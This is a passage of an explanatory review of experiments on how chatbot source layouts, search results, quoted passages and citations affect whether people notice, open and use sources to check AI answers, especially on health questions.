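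The pilot is weak evidence for a claim about most users. The trivia experiment by Yazan and colleagues is somewhat stronger evidence, though it did not involve health. Nearly a third of people in it never looked beyond the AI tools. The recommendation does not depend on exactly how many people check, because an accurate answer, unlike a better link, also helps readers who would never open a link.

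Accuracy alone would not protect someone like the woman with weak kidneys, because a statement about ibuprofen can be true in general and still be the wrong advice for her. The chatbot's maker can greatly reduce factual errors, but the user often has the information needed to tell whether a correct statement applies to her, so the chatbot would have to ask for it.

Some health answers also cite no sources, so a different layout cannot help users check them. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,481 of the AI summaries that Google shows for medical questions and found that 327 of them, about 9%, had no citations. Summaries were less likely to include citations when the question was longer, more complex or riskier.

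## Where on the screen do sources get noticed and used?

Two experiments from 2026 found that the position of sources on the screen affects how people look at them and how often they open them. In the first, American adults used a working chatbot to write short essays about public policy. In the second, Korean students looked at still images of chatbot answers about older people and digital technology. Neither tested medical advice, and the closest topics were a question about universal health care and a page about access to telemedicine.

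### Visible sources and accessible sources

Jiangen He and Jiqun Liu, who ran the essay experiment in *Seeing to Think?*, separate two properties of a source display. Visibility is whether the details of a source are on the screen without the reader having to ask for them. Accessibility here means how close those details are to the citation in the text, not whether disabled people can use the display. The researchers built one design for each combination:

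| | Details far from the citation (low accessibility) | Details close to the citation (high accessibility) |
|---|---|---|
| **Hidden at first (low visibility)** | Collapsible list: a button above the answer opens all the source cards | Hover card: a card appears when the pointer rests on a citation |
| **Always on show (high visibility)** | Footer: all the cards sit below the answer | Aligned sidebar: each card sits beside the text, level with its citation |

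All four designs had small clickable badges in the text, and their cards all showed the page's title, the website's name and icon, and a short extract. The comparison is therefore about where people found these details and how they reached them.

The aligned sidebar helps readers match claims to sources because they can look straight across from a sentence to its source. When citations are too close together for every card to line up with its sentence, the program spreads the cards out while keeping the squared distances from their ideal positions as small as possible. For example, two cards 100 pixels tall that both belong at a height of 300 pixels would be centred at about 250 and 350. Cards near the middle of the screen get priority, so the ones the reader is probably looking at stay closest to their sentences.

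### What the essay writers did with the sources

The 372 participants came from Prolific and were 45 years old on average. Each used one design and wrote about either universal health care, stricter regulation of social media, or gene editing that children would inherit. The chatbot searched the web and answered in up to about 400 words, with citations.

The participants could not ignore the sources. They first had to watch a video on how to open and verify sources in their design. To finish, they had to ask the chatbot at least four questions, write at least 50 words and cite at least four different sources. They could cite a source by dragging its badge or card into the essay. People with no such requirements would probably use sources less than these averages suggest:

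| Average per person | Collapsible list | Hover cards | Footer | Aligned sidebar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hovers over source cards | 5.5 | 6.2 | 26.0 | 33.1 |
| Hovers over citation badges | 18.2 | 16.6 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
| Times they opened a source | 4.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Total time reading opened sources (seconds) | 69 | 23 | 41 | 52 |
| Sources cited in the essay | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

People hovered over cards roughly four to six times as often when the cards were always visible. The gap shrinks when badge hovers are included, to about 23 or 24 hovers for the two designs that hid the cards, compared with 36 for the footer and 41 for the sidebar. Some of the remaining gap is probably incidental, because people can easily cross a large card on the way to something else and must hover over a card to drag it into an essay.

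An earlier experiment supports this suspicion. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) gave 394 people a similar essay task, with either one of the same four designs or no sources. They didn't require people to cite four sources, and people opened far fewer, 0.3 to 0.9 per person depending on the design. Yet people hovered over footer cards about 27 times, as often as in the later experiment. If those hovers reflected interest in the sources, the citation rule should have produced more of them. Sidebar hovers did rise from 24 to 33 in the later experiment, so the rule may have had some effect there.

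In both experiments, people opened the most sources with the collapsible list and the fewest with hover cards. A bare badge shows almost nothing, so a curious reader has to click it. A hover card shows the title and an extract, which may satisfy her even if the rest of the page gives an exception that applies to her.

People in every group seldom clicked through to sources. Each person went through about five rounds of question and answer and opened fewer than one source per round, ranging from about 0.9 with the collapsible list to 0.25 with hover cards. Even the collapsible-list group spent only 69 seconds on average reading the pages, in sessions that typically lasted 23 minutes. Reading varied so widely within each group that a few people may account for much of it.

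He and Liu suggest that the footer supports longer, less interrupted reading than hover cards, because the average reading session lasted 11.7 seconds with the footer and 7.0 seconds with hover cards. But both groups read for about 18 seconds each time they opened a source, if we divide total reading time by the number of openings. The published averages probably count people who opened nothing as zero, in which case they partly measure how many people opened a source.

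The designs also changed the order in which people worked. After writing, sidebar users turned to the sources next 52% of the time, compared with 32% for users of the collapsible list. These figures count accidental hovers as turning to the sources. Hover-card users more often added a citation and went straight back to writing. The researchers see a trade-off between maintaining workflow and stopping to verify.

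People who saw sources in a footer cited fewer of them after the fourth round, while people with the other designs kept citing. Each answer had its own footer, so finding an earlier source meant scrolling back through the conversation. Only about 39% of participants continued past the fourth round, so this pattern comes from a smaller and probably more motivated group. It could still matter in health conversations when someone asks several follow-up questions and then wants to return to a source from the first answer.

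### When did the sidebar help?

The aligned sidebar was associated with better essays only when the chatbot showed many citations. A language model, GPT-5.1, graded the essays on six aspects of critical thinking, including how well they combined sources, weighed evidence and avoided logical errors. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that allowed the effect of each design to vary with the number of citations. The predicted difference in overall score between the sidebar and the collapsible list was:

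difference = −0.36 + 0.02 × number of citations shown

With 10 citations, the sidebar scores 0.16 points lower. The designs score the same at 18 citations, and the sidebar scores 0.18 points higher at 27, which is about the average for the sidebar group. The published coefficients are rounded to two decimal places, so the point where the designs score the same could be anywhere from about 14 to 24 citations.

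The 18 citations appear to be a total for the whole conversation, not a single answer. The average participant saw about 26 citations over roughly five answers, or a little more than five per answer. A conversation of that length would reach the break-even point of 18 at between three and four citations per answer.

He and Liu think the sidebar divides people's attention, which is a drawback when there are few sources. They think it helps when there are many, because the writer can look at the list instead of remembering which source covered what. As the number of citations increased, the sidebar's advantage grew for combining sources, relying on facts over opinions and avoiding logical errors. Hover cards showed a similar pattern for weighing evidence, perhaps because people looked at one source at a time.

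The number of citations depended on what people asked and how long they continued, so the essays with many citations may also differ in other ways. Random assignment makes the four groups comparable overall, but it doesn't show that giving the same person more citations would make the sidebar more helpful.

The grading adds more uncertainty. Peczuh, Lehman and colleagues (2025), in *Toward LLM-Supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills*, developed the method using 500 essays by American school students. They set a minimum of 0.6 for agreement between graders, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5 reached 0.49 with only the grading instructions and 0.54 when given examples too. Only a smaller model trained on graded essays met the minimum, with 0.61.

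In addition, 91% of those school essays cited one source or none, while every participant in the chatbot experiment had to cite at least four. The essays therefore offered little chance to test how well a model grades the combining of sources. Random grading errors would tend to obscure a difference between designs rather than create one, but they make the size of the sidebar's benefit hard to judge.

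Better essays also don't show that people checked the chatbot's claims more carefully. Someone could combine five sources into a well-organised argument without testing whether any of them supports those claims. The experiment included no deliberate errors for people to find.

### Where 23 students looked

Pointer movements are only a rough guide to attention, because people can read a source without moving the pointer to it. Cho and Lim used an eye tracker, which estimates where on the screen a person is looking. In June 2026, they tested 23 students in their twenties at a university in Seoul, all regular chatbot users.

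Each student saw four simulated chatbot answers for 60 seconds each. They were told to imagine choosing a topic for a class presentation and to pick the one with the most solid evidence. Each layout had a different topic, such as social isolation or self-service kiosks, so the topic could explain a small part of any difference between layouts. The screens were still images, so the students could not click or scroll.

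The layouts were the four that Cho and Lim had found in commercial chatbots. The chips showed only a shortened web address, the three cards showed titles and addresses, and the side panel showed titles and summaries.

| Layout | Time to first look at a source (seconds) | Total time looking at sources (seconds) | Separate visits to the sources | Average visit (seconds) | Pupil diameter (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
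| Cards above the answer | 0.96 | 9.11 | 10.0 | 0.94 | 3.20 |
| Inline chips | 7.34 | 4.87 | 10.9 | 0.44 | 3.17 |
| Side panel | 11.17 | 10.77 | 4.3 | 3.18 | 3.30 |
| Bare links | 15.65 | 4.35 | 6.6 | 0.65 | 3.19 |

Students noticed the cards almost at once, and faster than any other layout, probably because the cards were large and sat where people start reading. The differences in speed among the chips, panel and links could be due to chance. Size alone was not enough to get sources noticed faster, since the panel had no clear advantage over the chips even though it took up more than eight times as much of the screen.

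The panel's 11.17 seconds is particularly unreliable. The screens appeared in random order, but the split was uneven, and 11 of the 23 students saw the panel first. Without those students, the panel's average falls to 5.45 seconds, though the cards are still fastest and the links slowest.

The order of the screens mattered because students got quicker with practice. They took 18.5 seconds on average to look at a source on their first screen and about four or five seconds on the third and fourth. By then they had answered questions about the earlier screens, including how trustworthy they seemed, and had probably learned to look for the sources. Someone who occasionally asks a chatbot a health question doesn't get this practice, so the first-screen average may be closer to how long they would take, although a disproportionate share of the data behind it comes from the panel.

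### Why long looking can mean difficulty

The students looked at the cards or the panel for about twice as long as at the chips or links. They may have looked longer because they could not tell which source supported which sentence, so the extra time does not necessarily mean they checked those sources more carefully.

If the woman with the sore knee looked back and forth between the chatbot's answer and three source cards, an eye tracker would record a lot of attention to sources, even though she was only trying to match one of them to a sentence.

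The interviews support this explanation. Ten of the 23 students wanted a way to match the panel's entries to the text, such as highlighting, and eight wanted the same for the cards. One asked, "which line corresponds to which card?" The students looked only briefly at the chips, but the chips got nine votes for best layout, against seven for the panel, five for the cards and one for the links.

This explanation is more convincing for the cards than for the panel. Matching sources to sentences should make students look back and forth, and they did return to the cards about ten times. They visited the panel only about four times, but each visit lasted more than three seconds, which looks more like reading. The panel's summaries gave them more to read, and some students may also have given up on matching its entries to the answer.

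Cho and Lim acknowledge that they cannot tell from gaze data whether people are reading usefully or having difficulty. They suggest testing whether people can find the source for a particular claim, which would settle the question better than more gaze data.

Students' pupils were also widest with the panel, by about a tenth of a millimetre. Pupils widen with mental effort, but also react to light and can appear to change size when the eyes turn. The panel also narrowed the answer column, which may have made the text harder to read. The researchers checked these possibilities and found none fully explained the result, but they treat it as exploratory.

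Six students called the chips the worst layout, and nine wanted to see a title or institution name before clicking one. Twelve wanted the same for the bare links.

### Did the layout change trust?

Layout had no detectable effect on trust in either experiment. The essay writers rated statements about whether the chatbot's information and references were trustworthy, and their ratings for the other designs did not differ significantly from those for the collapsible list. On a one-to-seven scale, the Korean students' average ratings ranged from 4.57 for bare links to 5.09 for the side panel, and differences of that size could easily arise by chance.

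Layout may still affect trust. The study had only 23 students and one question about trust, so its data are compatible with the panel scoring more than one point higher than the links. In the interviews, all 23 said that the way a chatbot presents its sources affects their trust. They may have been wrong about themselves, or the trust question may have missed what they meant.

He and Liu describe the stable ratings as a "design safety zone", in which designers can ask more of users without losing their trust. But a display that helped people check should lower their trust when the sources are poor and raise it when they are good. The average could stay the same whether or not that happened, and neither experiment deliberately varied the quality of the sources.

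A visible display of sources might also persuade people without helping them to check. In He and Liu's earlier experiment, people who saw sources in a sidebar moved further towards agreeing with the policy they wrote about than people who saw no sources. The other three designs had no significant effect on agreement. A sidebar could likewise make bad health advice more convincing, but one result on political topics is weak evidence for that.

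### Why two side panels gave different results

Side panels were associated with better synthesis in the essay experiment and with greater mental effort in the eye-tracking study. Both can be true, since combining several sources well may take more effort. But the panels also differed in ways that could explain the results.

The biggest difference is probably alignment. The essay writers saw cards level with the matching citations, while the Korean students saw a panel whose entries weren't linked to the text. The students' most common request for the panel was a way to match entries to text, which the aligned sidebar partly provides. No experiment has yet compared aligned and unaligned panels that are otherwise identical.

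Whether a list of sources that stays on the screen helps also depends on the task. An essay writer spends about 20 minutes gathering material and needs to find sources again, so the list saves work. The students had one minute to read an answer and decide whether it was well supported, so they had little use for such a list but still had to deal with a crowded screen.

The number of sources could also explain the difference, but only if the total over a conversation matters. The Korean students' panel gave a count of ten sources and showed four, both below the rough break-even point of 18. The essay writers saw more sources in total but only about five per answer. If a panel becomes useful when a single answer has many sources, the Korean students' panel should have been at least as likely to help.

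The two studies also measured effort differently. The essay writers rated their own workload, and the sidebar made no significant difference to it. When there were few citations, they rated the sources as less useful with the sidebar. By the rounded coefficients, that disadvantage would disappear only at about 35 citations, well above the average they saw. According to the model, at the average number of citations, the sidebar group wrote slightly better essays but found the sources slightly less useful. Asking people which layout they prefer may therefore be a poor way to find the one that helps them most.

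### Would this hold for a worried patient on a phone?

Phones matter because people often use them for personal health questions. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot from January 2026. On phones, questions about symptoms and health concerns were the second most common kind, after general health information. They also became more common in the evening and at night, when it is harder to reach a doctor or pharmacist.

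Two of the designs would have to change on a phone. The screen has no room for a panel beside the answer, as Cho and Lim point out, and a touchscreen has no pointer to hover with. A hover card would have to open with a tap, which people cannot do by accident as they read and may not think to try. The results for these designs would apply to phones only if people tapped about as readily as they hover.

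The advantage of cards above the answer seems more likely to carry over to phones, since people start reading at the top there too. But the cards would push the answer further down a small screen. Five of the Korean students disliked having sources before the content, and a frightened person may scroll past the cards to reach the advice.

The patient would also have to care about the sources without being told to. Both experiments gave people a reason to look at evidence, and people use sources less when nothing requires it. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* includes a small test in which 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine real chatbots, with no instructions about references. Hover and click rates stayed below 25% for every chatbot. The rate can be far lower in ordinary use. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*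 (2026) analyzed a month of browsing data from 900 people in the US, who clicked a source in Google's AI summaries on about 1% of the visits where a summary appeared. Neither study focused on health.

Worry about their health might make people read every source they can find, or make them accept the first reassuring sentence. Cho and Lim say their results still need to be tested on medical questions, because people see more risk in those questions.

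The sidebar helped essay writers combine sources into an argument, and it would help patients in the same way only if they had a similar task. The woman asking about ibuprofen needs to find one passage that covers people with weak kidneys who take ramipril and a diuretic, so a preview that opens at that passage seems to suit her better. Her conversation may also contain only a handful of citations, too few for the sidebar to have helped even the essay writers.

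Cho and Lim propose a similar design but have not yet tested it. Each chip would name the publisher and the page before the reader selects it. Selecting it would open an extract beside the answer and highlight both the claim in the answer and the sentence in the extract that supports it. A link would lead to the full page.

On a phone, the extract would probably have to cover part of the answer, which might hide the claim the reader is checking. Repeating the claim above the extract would be a simple fix. For medicines, the extract should also include any exceptions from elsewhere on the source page.

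## Does reference material beside the answer help people catch mistakes?

Besides the chatbot's own citations, an interface can show search results, passages from a source or a second AI's opinion next to an answer. Such material seems to help people accept right answers more than catch wrong ones, though the most direct test on health questions is small. Huang and Hong (2025), in *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, had 15 people judge the same 30 answers about Alzheimer's disease twice, first without Google results beside each answer and then with them.

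### Fifteen people and 30 answers

The participants were 22 to 27 years old, came from the researchers' university and had backgrounds in fields such as computer science. All but one used ChatGPT at least several times a week. All 15 said they used Google to check its answers, but only one claimed to always do so.

The researchers turned the 30 true-or-false statements in the Alzheimer's Disease Knowledge Scale into yes-or-no questions. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, got 28 right and two wrong. OpenAI replaced that model long ago, so its error rate is no guide to current chatbots, but the study is still useful for understanding how people judge an answer on a subject they don't know well.

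In the first phase, participants saw only the answer and relied on what they already knew. In the second, they also saw ten Google results, each with a text snippet and a link to the full page. The researchers had collected these using either the full question or keywords from it as the search query.

The screen also showed similarity scores, meant to indicate how much the texts overlapped. A language model called BERT turns each text into a list of numbers, and the score measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. Two texts can score high because they are alike in wording and topic, even if one doesn't support the other.

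For each answer, participants chose "correct", "incorrect" or "I'm not sure". The researchers scored "I'm not sure" the same way as "incorrect".

### Precision and recall

Huang and Hong measured checking skill with two figures that are common in research on search engines. Recall is the share of right answers that a person accepts. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. In the first phase, participants accepted an average of 19.60 of the 28 right answers and 1.00 of the two wrong ones, so:

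recall = 19.60 ÷ 28 = 0.70

precision = 19.60 ÷ (19.60 + 1.00) = 0.95

The table compares the two phases with an imaginary person who accepts every answer without reading it. F1 combines precision and recall into a single score.

| Average per person | Answer alone | With search results | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 28) | 19.60 | 21.67 | 28 |
| Right answers not accepted | 8.40 | 6.33 | 0 |
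| Wrong answers accepted (of 2) | 1.00 | 1.47 | 2 |
| Wrong answers not accepted | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Seconds per answer | 38.7 | 82.0 | – |

Participants' recall showed a statistically significant increase when they had the search results (p = 0.034). But an imaginary person who agreed with every answer would have perfect recall and a much higher F1 score than the real participants. Her precision would be almost as good as theirs, because only two of the answers were wrong. When nearly all the answers are right, people score well on these measures mostly by agreeing.

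The share of wrong answers that people did not accept is a better measure of catching mistakes, and it fell from 50% to 27%. With the search results on the screen, participants accepted 77% of the right answers and 73% of the wrong ones, so they could barely tell them apart. The paper's introduction reports that participants identified about 70% of incorrect responses, but that figure matches the recall for right answers.

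They also spent more than twice as long on each answer. Over 30 answers, that adds up to about 22 extra minutes, and they accepted two more right answers.

### What can two wrong answers show?

Across all 15 people, the number of times someone accepted a wrong answer rose from 15 to 22, out of a possible 30. The p-value was 0.052, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Even with a smaller p-value, the result would be weak evidence about other errors, because everyone judged the same two. More participants would only give a more precise estimate of how search results affect belief in those two statements.

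One wrong answer was that people have, in rare cases, recovered from Alzheimer's. Three participants rejected it in the first phase, but more people accepted it in the second, when the search results did not clearly contradict it. The other wrong answer was that tremor is common in Alzheimer's. Nobody rejected it at first, but three people did after seeing search results that mentioned the symptoms of Parkinson's disease.

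Participants therefore rejected a wrong answer outright only three times in the first phase. The researchers counted 15 cases in which participants did not accept a wrong answer, so the other 12 must have been "I'm not sure". In the second phase they counted eight such cases, of which at least three were outright rejections and at most five were "I'm not sure". So outright rejections did not fall, but participants were unsure less often and, on balance, moved towards believing the wrong answer.

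Being unsure can protect a patient. The woman with the sore knee may phone a pharmacist if she doubts the ibuprofen answer, but she probably won't if a few snippets seem to settle the matter.

### Did practice explain the gain?

Practice could explain some or all of the gain in recall. Every participant judged the answers alone first and with search results second, and no comparison group judged them twice without search results. A second look alone might change "I'm not sure" to "correct". People also tend to believe a statement more when they have read it before. Huang and Hong list their small, tech-savvy sample as a limitation, but they don't mention the order of the phases.

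The search results almost certainly caused the extra time, since practice usually makes people faster.

A fairer test would give each person two different sets of questions, one with search results and one without, and vary which came first. It would also need many more wrong answers.

### How a snippet can look like confirmation

Participants each opened an average of 20 of the roughly 300 links available, or two links for every three questions. They must therefore have judged most answers from the snippets.

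A snippet that shares words with the answer can easily look like confirmation. Someone who has just read that tremor is common in Alzheimer's may glance at a result containing "tremor", "common" and "disease" and feel reassured, even though the page is about Parkinson's. The similarity scores could make this worse, because "tremor is common in Parkinson's disease" would score highly against the same sentence about Alzheimer's. The study did not test whether the scores influenced anyone.

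Participants' comments about their choices fit this explanation. Eight preferred links that closely matched the query, while six looked for authoritative sources and three for familiar websites. They often named the World Health Organization, the US National Institutes of Health and the Mayo Clinic. Trusting these organisations is sensible, but a reliable page on Parkinson's doesn't provide evidence about Alzheimer's.

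Participants also found results from full questions more useful than results from keywords. Eight of the 15 rated the full-question results very or extremely useful, according to Huang and Hong's paper, although its abstract gives the figure as 86%.

People who opened more links tended to accept fewer wrong answers (correlation −0.63) and have better precision (correlation 0.53). With 15 people, the true correlations could be anywhere from weak to very strong. Opening a page may help because it shows what the snippet left out, such as which disease the sentence is about. But, as in Gayen and colleagues' pilot, the people who clicked more may have been more careful to begin with.

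### A wrong answer above real search results

*Can You Tell Me?* tested a similar combination, but started with a page of search results and added an AI answer. Each of its 261 participants searched for the answer to one of three health questions: whether antioxidants help with female subfertility, whether melatonin helps with jet lag, or whether traction helps with low back pain. The researchers set up the AI answer to be wrong whenever someone looked for a direct answer.

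With ordinary search results alone, 65.9% of participants answered correctly. With an incorrect summary above the results, only 43.2% did, and this group was about as confident as the first. Having search results on the same screen did not offset the summary's error.

As in the Alzheimer's study, people who opened pages did better. Of those who opened at least one search result, 62% answered correctly, compared with 40% of those who opened none. Only about four points of this 22-point gap arise because participants without an AI summary opened results more often and had no wrong summary to mislead them. The rest could come from what people read on the pages or from the kind of people who open them.

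About 40% of the snippets contained only a "yes" answer and 19% only a "no". People favoured the "yes" snippets even more strongly, giving them 93 of their 166 first clicks, while snippets with only a "no" got three. This lean towards "yes" helps when the right answer is yes, as it was for melatonin (89% of participants were correct), but hurts when the right answer is no, as it was for antioxidants (42%) and traction (33%). "Yes" can also be the wrong answer to a question such as "May I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?"

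Reading more search results does not always help either. *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (2024) simulated a "lazy" user, who takes the first yes-or-no answer in the results, and a "diligent" one, who takes the majority view of three. The diligent user made no fewer wrong decisions than the lazy one. Between 10% and 15% of the answers in the results were wrong, so if the errors were independent, the majority of three would be wrong only about 3% to 6% of the time. Health websites may repeat the same mistakes, and results further down the page may be worse, which could explain why the extra results didn't help.

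People don't necessarily find more accurate answers with a search engine than with a chatbot. In *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation* (Simmich, 2025), 97 adults in Queensland, Australia, looked up practical information about health services. Microsoft Copilot users averaged 68.2% accuracy, and Google users averaged 65.9%. Nobody had both tools, so the study can't show whether the combination would have been better. When two tools are about equally accurate, comparing their answers helps mainly if they make different mistakes.

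### Passages from the source

Selected passages save people from searching through whole pages. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of supporting material by having 162 Americans check 15 AI-generated answers about articles on threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. An information button beside each answer opened a panel with the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, or an explanation from an AI.

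| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 41% |

The last row is an estimate from the two rows above it, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. People with the AI explanation caught only about half as many errors as the others, but they accepted nearly every right answer, which offset the errors they missed.

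The setup put the AI explanation at a disadvantage. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes explained why the answer was wrong despite this instruction. An AI instructed to look for errors might have done much better.

The results for passages are more encouraging, since people worked faster with them than with the full article and caught at least as many errors. But participants only had to decide whether an answer matched one article, not whether the article was right or applied to them. For answers that summarised several points, people with the full article were somewhat more accurate than people with passages, though that difference could be due to chance. This is a concern for answers about medicines, because an exception may be in a paragraph that the program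 didn't select.

People seem to use source documents when they are easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites, with two source documents a click away in the same window. Participants most often named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when the AI also explained its verdict. Everyone had access to the documents, so we can't tell from this experiment how many mistakes people would have missed without them.

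### When doctors judge the passages

Medical training doesn't remove the problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. After giving their own answer, they saw one from an AI system called CORA, along with passages from guidelines and a textbook. They had to rate whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

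Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. As in the Alzheimer's study, everyone answered alone first, so some of the gain may come from thinking again. The researchers then looked at the cases in which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both:

| What the physician did | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Started wrong and adopted CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
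| Started right and resisted CORA's wrong answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. They had to rate every passage, so they can't have overlooked them. The study also hid the names of the sources, so a publisher's fame can't have swayed them. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof even when it lacks the fact needed to answer the question.

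The bottom row covers only 48 decisions, and the physicians decided which passages were supportive. A doctor may rate a passage as unsupportive because she is already sure of the right answer, so her knowledge would explain both the rating and her resistance. An experiment would have to assign good and misleading passages at random to separate the effect of the passage from the effect of the doctor's knowledge. Patients would probably find misleading passages harder to recognise because they know less medicine.

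### Agreement and conflict

Material that agrees with an answer may influence people more than material that conflicts with it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this with 240 people who judged used-car prices with an AI's advice. Some saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, which meant that agreement did not make the advice more likely to be correct.

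When the two verdicts agreed, showing them made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Acceptance of right advice rose from 70.8% to 80.0%, and the share of wrong advice that people overrode fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them barely changed how often people overrode wrong advice (46.2% without seeing the conflict and 46.7% with it).

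Both verdicts came from the same AI model, so even real agreement between them would have been weak evidence. Agreement is also weak evidence when two health websites copied their text from a third, or when two chatbots were trained on similar material. Mishra and colleagues suggest people may have ignored the conflict because nothing on the screen explained what it meant.

*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports experiments in which people judged the sentiment of texts with an AI's recommendation. Participants who requested second opinions accepted fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting more right ones, but only when the second opinions agreed with the AI fairly often. Perhaps people treat disagreement as a warning only when it is rare.

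### When is it worth showing the other side?

Showing people both sides of an argument helps most when the chatbot is unreliable. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, one AI adviser argued for one side and was right half the time, while in others, two advisers argued opposite sides. Participants reached the right judgment in 60.0% of sessions with one adviser and 70.1% with two. Those with mainstream views abandoned a correct judgment in 22.9% of single-adviser sessions and 8.6% of debates.

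But an adviser that is wrong half the time is far worse than the chatbot in the Alzheimer's study, which was right on 28 of 30 questions. The published counts show that people with a single adviser ended up right about 84% of the time when the adviser was right, and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If p is the share of questions that the adviser gets right, the single adviser and the debate do equally well when:

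84p + 37(1 − p) = 70

The solution is p ≈ 0.70. Above that, people would do better with the single adviser than with the debate, as long as they responded to a more reliable adviser in the same way. With an adviser as accurate as the Alzheimer's chatbot, they would be right about 81% of the time, compared with 70% with the debate.

Showing opposing material with every answer would therefore probably do more harm than good, especially as each session took about 11 minutes. Opposing material makes more sense for questions where the chatbot is often wrong or where a mistake would be dangerous. For the ibuprofen question, it could be a one-line warning beside the answer that people who take ramipril and a diuretic need medical advice before taking ibuprofen. This would also avoid the problem in the used-car experiment, because readers would learn what the conflict means for them.

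## Do citations lead people to check, or stand in for checking?

Citations get some people to look at sources, but they also slightly raise trust in answers that most people never check. In an experiment with nearly 5,000 US adults, participants trusted an answer about as much when one of its links was broken or irrelevant as when all of them were sound.

Citations could make readers more likely to check a chatbot's health answers, because someone who doubts a sentence about taking ibuprofen for a few days can open the source in a second. But readers may instead take a citation as a sign that the claim is well supported, and never open the source or phone a pharmacist.

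People describe both reactions. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users. One said a link makes it seem that the chatbot "actually went in and did research". Another said she would click on a source, but probably not if she was in a rush. The researchers also surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI at least monthly, and reviewing the chatbot's sources was one of the most common ways of verifying an answer. Only 14 people said they always verify, and 39 said they never do.

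### When people do look

Some of the best evidence for the hopeful view of citations comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), which did not involve health. In a small study, people thought aloud while answering factual questions with ChatGPT. When ChatGPT was wrong and they checked its sources, they avoided the error seven times and accepted it four times.

In a follow-up experiment, 308 people each answered eight questions with help from a fictional chatbot that was wrong half the time. They relied less on its wrong answers when it listed three sources. The researchers had asked them not to search the web, so the links were the only evidence outside the answer. At home, people have other ways to check, so links may make less difference.

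Citations may work better when people can see the evidence quickly. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations opened a small window showing the analysis behind a chatbot's claim about data. With these citations, people rated correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate than with no explanation.

### No citations, one or five

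In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions on any subject. Each person saw zero, one or five citations per answer. The citations appeared only as numbers, and hovering over one showed a web address. For some people, the addresses came from a Google search for the text of the answer. For others, the program picked them at random from earlier participants' questions. People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

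| Citations per answer | Average trust | People who hovered at least once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | – |
| One | 8.10 | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Five | 8.17 | 59 of 101 (58%) |

One citation raised trust by about 0.4 points, and four more added almost nothing. People hovered over a citation in about 10% of the answers that had citations (193 of 1,976). The researchers call this checking, but hovering showed only the web address, which identifies the website but not what the page says.

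More than twice the share of people hovered over citations when they saw five instead of one. People were randomly assigned to see five, so the extra citations probably caused the increase, which supports the view that citations lead people to check. Some of the increase may have been accidental, since a pointer is more likely to cross a row of five numerals than a single one.

### Does doubt make people check?

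Ding and colleagues interpret their results using the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. A customer who trusts a mechanic, for example, doesn't stand over the car during the repair. On this account, a citation raises trust because it makes monitoring possible, but a person who does monitor shows doubt. Consistent with this, people who gave lower trust ratings hovered over citations more.

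The data do not show that doubt caused the hovering. The researchers assigned the citations at random, but people chose whether to hover. They also rated their trust afterwards, as in Yazan and colleagues' trivia experiment, so seeing an irrelevant address may have lowered their ratings. Cautious people may also hover more and give lower ratings.

Ding and colleagues compared people's ratings of the three answers before they hovered over a citation with their ratings of the three answers after, and found no significant change, even when the citations were random. Hovering therefore probably did little lasting damage to trust in the chatbot, though it may have lowered trust in the answer on the screen.

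The evidence that random citations raise trust is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. In the published model, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations. Random citations raised it by 0.27 points less, a gain of only about 0.13 points that could easily be due to chance.

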